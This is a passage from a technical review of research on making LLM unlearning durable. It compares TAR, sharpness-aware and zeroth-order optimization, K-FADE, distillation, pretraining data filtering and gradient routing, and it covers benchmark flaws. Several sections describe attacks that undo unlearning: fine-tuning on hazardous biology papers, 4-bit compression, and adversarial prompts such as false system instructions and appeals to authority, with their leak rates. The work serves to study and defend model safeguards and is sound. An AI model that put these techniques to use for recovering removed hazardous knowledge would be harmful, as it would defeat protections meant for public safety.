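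Another experiment supports that reading. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the initial unlearning and ran only the outer loop, attacks that fine-tuned the model on hazardous material lowered its score on the biology questions from 47.3% to 35.5%. They also report that whenever TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model does badly on general knowledge. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from fine-tuning that breaks the model. They consider this the attacker's problem, but it also affects honest users whose data includes text from the forget set.

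Fine-tuning works better for users with clean data. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### Updating against the worst nearby change

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated fine-tuning run with a single small change to the weights. They adapted sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that researchers first developed to help models perform well on new data. The problem has two players:

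min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ L_retain(θ)

L_forget is low when the model has forgotten. The inner maximization finds the weight change δ, of length at most ρ, that restores the most forgotten knowledge. The outer minimization finds weights that keep L_forget low even after that change.

Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, but for a small ρ the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change points directly up it:

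δ = ρ × g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the forget loss. If g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.01, then δ = (0.006, 0.008). Each training step calculates g, moves the weights by δ, and calculates the forget gradient again at the new position. It then returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient there, together with the usual retain gradient.

To a first approximation, this minimizes L_forget + ρ‖g‖. The second term penalizes steepness, so training favours a flat region where a small change to the weights in any direction restores little of the forgotten knowledge.

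Unlearning with SAM needs one more gradient per step than ordinary unlearning. When Lang and colleagues compared optimizers on MUSE, SAM took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as standard training. It still takes much less compute than TAR, since Fan and colleagues needed only 125 steps to unlearn WMDP's biology material with NPO.

They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B models on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scores about 65%.

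| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | After 20 examples | After 60 examples | After three passes over 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Ascent with a retain term | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Ascent with a retain term and SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

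SAM slowed relearning considerably when the attacker had 20 examples. With 60 examples, even the best version regained about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost in unlearning. RMU benefited least from SAM, probably because it changes only three layers while an attacker can change all 32. Applying the simulated change to layers 1–7 instead of only layers 5–7 helped somewhat.

The benefit was smaller on MUSE. After relearning, the score for reciting the news articles was 51.5 with SAM and 56.6 without it, compared with 58.3 for the original model. For the Harry Potter novels, the scores were 58.4 with SAM and 67.5 without it.

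These limits may arise partly because the simulated change is so small. Spread over 7 billion weights, a total length ρ of 0.01 averages about 10⁻⁷ per weight, roughly a tenth of the typical unlearning change that *Forgetting That Sticks* reported. Increasing ρ does not easily fix this. On the novels, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut knowledge of the retained text from 35.5 to 23.9, and knowledge of the novels after relearning was slightly higher than with the smaller ρ.

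### Random noise and slower relearning

Random smoothing adds random noise to the weights and minimizes the forget loss over several draws. This prepares the model for an average small change to its weights, whereas SAM prepares it for the worst one. Fan and colleagues tested random smoothing on NPO with three draws per step. After relearning on 20 examples, the model scored 35%, compared with 43% for plain NPO and 30% with SAM (lower is better). After relearning on 60 examples, it scored 59%. Averaging the weights saved at different points in training gave similar results, at 31% and 60%.

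*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* adds noise to the activations to protect what the model should keep, rather than to prevent relearning. It addresses harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. After a model forgets Orla Venn, for example, a question about church music that mentions Skerrow might produce nonsense. The paper likens this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, because unlearning has taught the model to link "Skerrow" with scrambled activations. Adding small random noise to the activations for retained text during unlearning makes later layers less sensitive to such disturbances.

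Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make relearning itself slow. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its remaining error over K steps:

delay = Σₜ (error after t steps − lowest achievable error)

Suppose two models start with an excess error of 0.9. If one model's error then falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its delay is 1.8. If the other's falls to 0.2 and then 0, its delay is 1.1, which suggests that it still held useful traces of the data. But the measure also rises with the starting error, so a model can get a long delay just by becoming very bad at the forget set.

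For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that the delay cannot exceed the initial excess loss multiplied by the condition number, which is the ratio of the loss surface's steepest curvature to its shallowest. A high ratio slows training, because steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress along the shallow ones. Freshly initialized networks tend to have high ratios, so the method moves the weights part of the way back towards a random start at every step:

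new weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × random weights − ηR + cηF

Here R and F are the gradients of the prediction loss on the retain and forget sets, η is the learning rate, and c, between 0 and 1, keeps the ascent weaker than the descent.

On image classifiers, this produced long delays and accuracy close to the retrained model's. In Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adding both the noise and the ascent to an existing method called SalUn shortened the delay from 530 to 507 instead of lengthening it, so the model relearned the unwanted images faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam, the first-order optimizer they had to use there in place of plain gradient descent. Adam is also the usual choice for fine-tuning language models, and Tran and Woo did not test the method on them, so it has little support in that setting so far.

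### Cruder optimizers, more durable forgetting

All of these methods change what the training minimizes. Lang and colleagues kept the objective and changed only the optimizer. They ranked optimizers by how much information they use. Sophia, which estimates curvature, ranks highest, followed by Adam, then versions that compress each update to 8 bits or 1 bit, and finally zeroth-order methods.

A 1-bit update keeps only the sign of each number, so (0.002, −0.5) becomes (1, −1) and every weight moves the same distance. The team tested two such optimizers, signSGD and signAdam. A zeroth-order optimizer estimates the gradient from the loss alone:

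estimate = average over u of [f(θ + μu) − f(θ − μu)] / (2μ) × u

where u is a random direction and μ a small distance. If the loss is 2.003 after a step of 0.001 along u and 2.001 after the opposite step, the estimated slope is 0.002 / 0.002 = 1, and the optimizer moves the weights against u.

The argument for durability is that this estimate, averaged over many directions, equals the gradient of a smoothed loss:

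f_μ(θ) = average over u of f(θ + μu)

A zeroth-order optimizer therefore performs random smoothing automatically. It settles on weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, so a later disturbance of similar size should do less harm.

Smoothing is only part of the explanation, because forgetting lasted better after zeroth-order training than after first-order training on a smoothed loss. Lang and colleagues suspected that zeroth-order training led to a different region of weights. They tested this by mixing the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not behave like the originals, but mixtures of the Adam and sign-based models largely did, which suggests that the Adam and sign-based models lie in one continuous low-loss region.

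Zeroth-order updates are imprecise, so the proposed hybrid alternates 20 Adam steps with 20 zeroth-order steps (50 of each for the news articles) and ends with a zeroth-order round. The next table shows results for NPO on the Harry Potter novels. Before compression, the first two scores were zero for every unlearned model except the zeroth-order one, which scored 20.7 and 23.9.

| Optimizer | Recitation at 4 bits | Knowledge of the novels at 4 bits | Retained knowledge before compression | Retained knowledge at 4 bits |
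|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.3 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam | 48.5 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Adam with SAM | 30.0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 46.0 |
| signAdam | 30.7 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| signSGD | 15.6 | 20.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Adam with random smoothing | 34.5 | 23.4 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.2 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

Every alternative to plain Adam reduced the amount of text that came back, and with the hybrid none came back. But the hybrid model scored only 28.4% on HellaSwag and 23.5% on a set of school science questions, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original model scored 50.0% and 37.3%. Adam's model was only slightly better than the hybrid, at 31.0% and 27.3%. With gradient ascent and a retain term, switching from Adam to the hybrid lowered the HellaSwag score from 41.7% to 30.8%. The forgetting on the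 novels may therefore have lasted partly because the model was damaged.

The news articles are a fairer test, because general ability largely survived there. With NPO at 4 bits, the hybrid scored 8.4 on recitation, compared with 34.0 for Adam, and 32.0 on knowledge of the forgotten articles, compared with 50.0. Its retained knowledge was also lower, at 34.0 compared with 47.0. The hybrid's forgetting did not always survive compression. With gradient ascent and a retain term, compression raised its knowledge of the forgotten articles from 25.7 to 40.0.

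Sign-based optimizers helped mainly against compression. After 100 steps of relearning on MUSE, they beat Adam only occasionally, while the zeroth-order optimizer gave the lowest scores on forgotten material among the single optimizers. On WMDP's biology questions, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 40 forget examples for several passes. The hybrid resisted this relearning better than Adam or SAM under both NPO and RMU. Models unlearned with the zeroth-order optimizer alone started out worse because they had forgotten less, but they overtook the hybrid after more passes. Results on TOFU were similar, and the hybrid offered the best compromise.

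Making the forgetting more durable adds little time. For NPO on the novels, Adam took 18.9 minutes, the hybrid 21.9 and SAM 35.9. These times exclude the search for a learning rate and retain weight.

### What curvature adds

The main benefit of second-order methods is precision, since curvature indicates which weights can change without disturbing retained knowledge. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, start from an approximation. If a small update δ changes the weights, the KL divergence on the retain set is about

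½ δᵀGδ

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which records how sensitive the model's predictions on retained text are to each pair of weights. The update that raises the forget set's prediction loss most for a given divergence is proportional to G⁻¹g, with g now the gradient of that prediction loss. If g = (1, 1) and G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update is proportional to (0.01, 1). The first weight matters a hundred times as much to retained text, so it moves a hundredth as far.

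SOUL, the method by Jia and colleagues, uses only the diagonal of the curvature, so it misses cases where changes to two weights would cancel out each other's effect on retained text. McKinney and colleagues use a richer approximation, K-FAC, which represents each layer's share of G by two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these two matrices contain about 34 million numbers, compared with 280 trillion in the layer's full block of G.

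An engineer must compute these matrices from the retain set before unlearning can start. The most accurate variant needs another pass over the data, and on TOFU it took about as long as retraining the model. Using 900 retained examples cut the time to roughly that of SimNPO. The engineer can then reuse the matrices to try different step sizes and to handle later unlearning requests.

The resulting method, K-FADE, needed one step to forget 20 TOFU authors. Its forget quality was 0.85 and model utility 0.57, compared with 0.02 and 0.52 for SimNPO at its default settings. SOUL's forget quality was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, because the model trained with it answered questions about the forgotten authors with strings of Cyrillic and other characters, which a retrained model would not do. On WMDP, K-FADE forgot about as much as RMU but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less, with an average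 KL divergence of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU.

Despite this precision, the forgetting did not last. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models for 200 steps after unlearning with K-FADE, RMU or ELM, another method for erasing concepts, nearly all of the biology knowledge returned. K-FADE held up better than the others against fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but not on harmless papers about related biology. In compression tests by Lang and colleagues, more of the forgotten text returned with Sophia, SOUL's optimizer, than with Adam.

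McKinney and colleagues suggest repeating the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, which costs almost nothing if the company has saved the original update:

repaired model = fine-tuned model + (unlearned model − original model)

Adding the update lowered the biology score again even after fine-tuning on the forget set itself, and K-FADE's update worked much better for this than those of RMU or ELM. The method suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights, but someone who has downloaded the weights would not add the update.

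### Attacks inside and outside the training

TAR's robustness depends heavily on which attacks its training includes. One early version failed against an attacker who fine-tuned first on retained text and then on hazardous biology, which raised accuracy to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, and accuracy after the 500-step version fell to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. This fix required discovering the attack before release, because a released model cannot be recalled for more training. The final version was still less reliable against fine-tuning through adapters and at some learning rates outside the range used in training.

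| Method | Changes included in training | Tests outside that training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 64-step fine-tuning runs on several kinds of data | 500-step runs with new data, optimizers and learning rates; adapters | Held against most, with gaps |
| SAM | The worst small weight change, calculated from the forget set | Fine-tuning on forget examples, news, maths or film reviews; adversarial prompts | Slower relearning; no loss of forgetting under the prompts |
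| Noise in activations | Random disturbance of retained text | Ordinary questions containing forgotten words | Fewer disrupted answers |
| Tran and Woo's method | Random noise and shrinking of the weights | Relearning by gradient descent and by Adam | Slower in image classifiers, faster in Stable Diffusion |
| Hybrid optimizer | Small random weight changes | 4-bit compression; fine-tuning on forget or retain examples | More durable than Adam in most tests |
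| K-FADE | None | 200 steps on Wikipedia text, related biology or forget examples | Most knowledge returned |

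## Distillation and data filtering as more durable alternatives (2024–2026)

Training against simulated attacks, flattening the loss and using cruder optimizers all edit a finished model. Other researchers doubt that such edits can do more than suppress knowledge. They think developers have to filter the knowledge out of the training data or distill the model into a new one that doesn't learn it.

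### A perfect imitation of the retrained model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (a different group from the Lee and colleagues who built MUSE) tested this view in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) by giving unlearning an unrealistically good target. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a retrained model on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to copy the second one's predictions in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero, so its outputs nearly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean.

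When fine-tuned on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the retrained model did. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the retrained model just as closely, learned Korean at about the same speed as the retrained model. The two imitators made nearly identical predictions and differed only in their starting weights, so the first must have kept something useful from its original training. The same thing happened when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. This is a problem for any method that works only on a model's outputs, because even a perfect match with the retrained model does not guarantee removal.

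### Unlearn, add noise, distil

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A retrained model is rarely available as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues used as teachers models unlearned by ordinary methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, or maximizing the entropy of predictions on the forget set. The student started from random weights and learned to match the teacher's predictions on the original training corpus.

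Nobody has to find the Korean passages in that corpus, because the teacher's predictions on Korean are uninformative and the student learns little from them. Only the first step, ordinary unlearning, requires labelled examples, and these came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Distilled students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, but their durability depended on how well the teacher had forgotten. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher correctly answered 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to retain, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the entropy-based teacher. The RMU teacher's student was also less durable.

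Starting from random weights costs about as much as retraining. The full method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), therefore only partly damages the unlearned model before distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an unlearned weight of 0.5 and a random draw of 0.3 give a new weight of 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the original weight from 0.5 to 0.2. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking without any noise could also work. They stopped distillation when the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, or after one pass through the corpus.

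Raising α made the forgetting more durable and the repair longer. Lee and colleagues attacked each model with 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set, about 8 million tokens of Korean, at ten learning rates, and scored it at the most damaging rate. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the compute. That figure counts only training steps. It excludes running the teacher at each distillation step, which would add roughly a third to UNDO's compute and remove much of the saving.

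The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and distilled it on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. Its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% when the damage was set at α = 0.25, and to 25%, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6. At the lower setting, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's hazardous knowledge, but other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the short distillation. This is plausible because the small models needed 20–35% of their training corpus to recover from α = 0.6, but they did not test a longer run on Gemma.

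### Filtering out a subject before training

Jang and colleagues object to data cleaning because each new request means retraining. That objection is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because a developer can choose which subjects to exclude before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text related to WMDP's biology questions.

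O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. They had a Llama model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then read the rest and rejected only those it judged hazardous. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the language model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

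They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of fine-tuning on the hazardous papers. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

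The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the attacker's main difficulty.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

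Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models that another team trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no such knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

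### Filtering as a delay

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared chess models that were never trained on how to reply to check with models that learned this and then lost it through methods such as gradient ascent or RMU. When both groups were then trained on the missing replies, the models that had never learned them needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level.

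The unlearned models could recover even without those replies. Within 12 steps of further training on other chess positions, models unlearned with gradient ascent assigned 81–91% of their probability to legal escapes from check, counting only legal moves and moves that left the king in check. For models that had never learned the skill, this share changed by less than three percentage points. The difference was smaller in ordinary text. On a test of grammatical agreement, models without earlier training needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the unlearned models, partly because unlearning had not reduced the skill as far.

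Keeping knowledge out generally lasts longer than unlearning it, but the protection weakens as the model improves at everything else. Marosi and Antal withheld the names of capital cities from the training data of 7-billion-parameter models, then reintroduced them at different points in training. At three successive points late in training, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens needed to learn the capitals from scratch. Another model, trained with 97% of the text on the programming language Rust removed, closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. A filter that protects today's model may therefore protect a more capable one less well. Marosi and Antal also note that the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining.

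### Sending unwanted knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing trains the model on the unwanted text but controls where the model stores what it learns. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added spare neurons to a model before training. For chosen tokens in the forget set, they directed the updates in certain layers mainly to these neurons. After training, they deleted the spare neurons and repaired the rest of the model with a little fine-tuning on retained text.

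In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the forget set, then handles each training example according to its label.

| Text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as retain | All except reserved | All except reserved |
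| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose a sentence about Orla Venn has a gradient of 0.4 for an ordinary weight and 0.3 for a reserved one, and the learning rate is 0.1. Normal training would change the weights by −0.04 and −0.03. Masking reduces the first change to zero and leaves the second at −0.03. The retain examples teach the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting those weights to zero after training does less damage.

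Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then counted how many fine-tuning steps each model took to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps | Biology-related tokens in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
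| Filtering biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient, and the resulting model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered ones. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early, when the two had the same general ability. In the later stages of relearning, both models relearned biology at similar rates. Some of SGTM's apparent durability may therefore come from the model's weaker general ability.

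*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related design with components called sinks that developers can switch off. In the paper, a model with its sinks switched off relearned Harry Potter text at nearly the same rate as a retrained model, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

Most experiments with gradient routing have used small models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the method to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning by sending updates to adapters on a frozen model. Removing an adapter can undo what the model learned during this training, but it cannot remove anything already in the frozen weights.

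### Missing and wrong labels

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. Gradient routing partly protects against this through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled sentences have trained the reserved neurons to predict "Skerrow" after Venn's name, those neurons also respond to an unlabelled sentence about her. This keeps the prediction error small, so the ordinary weights change little.

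Shilov and colleagues measured leakage from unlabelled data in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144 million, or about 0.7%. By the same measure, a filter leaks 100% of the text it misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest of these is tiny by current standards.

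Cloud and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on children's stories and tried to remove what the models learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. Gradient routing beat data filtering when some of these stories were unlabeled, even after fine-tuning on 64 of the stories meant to be forgotten. Filtering was the most durable method when every story had a label, and routing then did no better than RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage it caused.

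Wrongly labelling harmless text as hazardous also wastes training data. Shilov and colleagues note that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter discards the harmless ones, while gradient masking stores what the model learns from them in weights that the developer will delete. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduce this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents.

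Distillation passes on the teacher model's errors. If the forget set omits part of a subject and the teacher retains that material, the student will probably learn it too.

### Requests that arrive after training

The next table compares these approaches with ordinary gradient-based unlearning.

| Approach | When labels are needed | Compute | Durability | Deletion request after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
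| Gradient-based unlearning | After training, for a forget set and usually a retain sample | Often minutes or hours on a few GPUs, plus the search for settings | Fine-tuning often reverses it within tens or hundreds of steps | Yes |
| Unlearning, then distillation | After training, for under 0.01% of the corpus in small tests | 60–80% of the steps of retraining for full durability | Equal to retraining in small models, less clear in Gemma | Yes, at close to the cost of retraining |
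| Filtering | Before training, for the whole corpus | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance* | Withstood 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, far less in some other tests | Only by retraining |
| Gradient masking | Before or during training, though much of the corpus can stay unlabelled | 5–6% more training | Equal to strict filtering in a small model | Only if the reserved weights hold that data |

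If Orla Venn asks for deletion after training, gradient masking helps only if the developer had already reserved weights for text about her. Weights reserved for biology would not help. Distillation can handle her request, but repeating it for each later request would require the heavy computation that Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to avoid.

Distillation also raises a privacy problem. The student learns from the teacher's predictions on the original corpus, which may still include Venn's sentence. The company would have to keep processing her data to forget it, unless it first found and removed every copy.

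### Does preparation buy durability?

The results so far suggest that forgetting lasts longer when developers prepare more. Gradient ascent needs little more than a forget set and is easy to reverse, while the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* required screening an entire corpus and was far more durable. But UNDO matched filtering in small models with very few labels and a lot of computation, so durability does not always require extensive labelling. More preparation does not always help either, since K-FADE's curvature calculations did not make its forgetting last.

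*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is a clearer exception, using gradient ascent during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. This added about 2% more steps and required no new labels.

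They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until each model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For models with about a billion weights, this took the following numbers of tokens.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
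| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, with little change in its general ability. In a smaller model, plain ascent also balanced durability and general ability better than six other forget losses. Gradient ascent severely damages finished models but seems to do much less harm during pretraining, perhaps because ordinary training keeps repairing the damage.

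Filtering a fifth of the corpus, however, gave very little protection here. This may be partly because the unfiltered model had not been fine-tuned on PubMed, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the style of medical papers. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles, which made its performance harder to match. Even the strongest result in *DETER* was modest in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

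Labeling individual tokens did not help either. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent only to medical tokens in their smallest model, it did less damage to the model's performance on biology. But retraining the model then took only 2.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times when ascent covered whole documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

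Timing may matter more than the amount of preparation, but starting earlier is not always better. With the same number of gradient ascent steps, Glarou and Jaggi's 521-million-parameter model was 16 times as hard to retrain as a filtered model when ascent began 60% of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as hard when ascent began at the start of pretraining. The early start did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

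## What the benchmark scores miss (2024–2026)

Most of the comparisons so far depend on scores from a few benchmarks. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on LLM unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% tested methods with separate sets of questions about the material to forget and the material to keep. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the papers. *Position* calls these benchmarks weak measures of progress because a method can score well by telling the two kinds of question apart.

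### Small changes to the questions

The tests involved no attacker, only ordinary questions on each benchmark's subject. On TOFU, each prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. One prompt asked for the names of an author born in Astana, whom the model should have forgotten, and another born in Accra. A retrained model named only the author born in Accra. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors declined the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set and then corrupts them, left the prompt uncorrupted, and the model named both authors.

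Over many such pairs, both methods did much worse on the question about the retained author than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent's scores started lower but hardly changed, so the standard test exaggerated the other two methods' advantage over it.

To test unlearning on WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each harmless MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better after the change, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. In the model unlearned with RMU, the change lowered accuracy across MMLU by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. RMU's usual MMLU score is close to the original model's, so it does not reveal this weakness.

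A method can also do well without changing the model. One filter replaced a response with a refusal whenever the full name of a forgotten author appeared in the question or the answer. It caught every question in the two smaller TOFU forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, missing one that gave only a surname. It would also miss a question that described an author without naming them, such as one about "the organ repairer from Skerrow".

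ECO's developers trained its WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions. The classifier learned to rely on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory line that the testing software placed before many of the harmless questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing. They recommend that benchmarks include some questions withheld from developers, in formats the developers have not seen.

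### Prompts that recover forgotten answers

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether deliberate prompting could recover answers that a model seemed to have forgotten. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on TOFU's fictional authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Four of these change the weights, and the other two change the input. ICUL adds examples with wrong answers to the prompt, and SPUL trains a few extra input vectors.

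The attacks targeted only the four methods that change weights, using the 40 questions about TOFU's two-author forget set. A second model wrote eight kinds of prompt for each question and revised the ones that failed. The prompts used role play, appeals to authority, false system instructions, direct requests, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice, step-by-step answers and text completion. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak.

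| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Adversarial responses that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | 84.3 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.445 | Not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.228 | Not attacked |

For the three methods with forget quality above 0.91, 73% to 75% of responses leaked information, not far below the rate for the model without unlearning. Appeals to authority and false system instructions caused leaks most often, at 82.5% to 90%, while multiple-choice prompts did so least often, at 45% to 70%.

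Direct requests, which are close to plain questions, also succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so clever prompting explains only part of the gap between forget quality and the leak rate. Forget quality compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, while the leak rate is based on what the model writes, with further attempts after a failure.

The leak rate is also uncertain. One of the researchers checked ten responses and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the SimNPO model's response listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, yet it scored 0.739. In another, a correct disclosure scored 0.190 and was not counted as a leak. Across all 1,280 responses, the scores correlated strongly (0.924) with overlap in wording, but a false answer that follows the right sentence pattern also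 has a lot of overlap.

This matters because a retrained model would often give plausible false answers. The table compares against a model that has learned everything, so it does not show how often a retrained model would appear to leak. In one of the study's main examples, a SimNPO model correctly gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. Other answers are much harder to explain by guessing. For example, the NPO model repeated word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. Some forgotten answers clearly came back, but 40 questions and one small model are not enough to establish how often this happens in general.

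Translating the questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 responses. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. However, Gupta and colleagues used a different measure for the translated questions, overlap with the reference answer. A correct answer in Hindi would share almost no wording with an English reference, so the measure may have missed some leaks.

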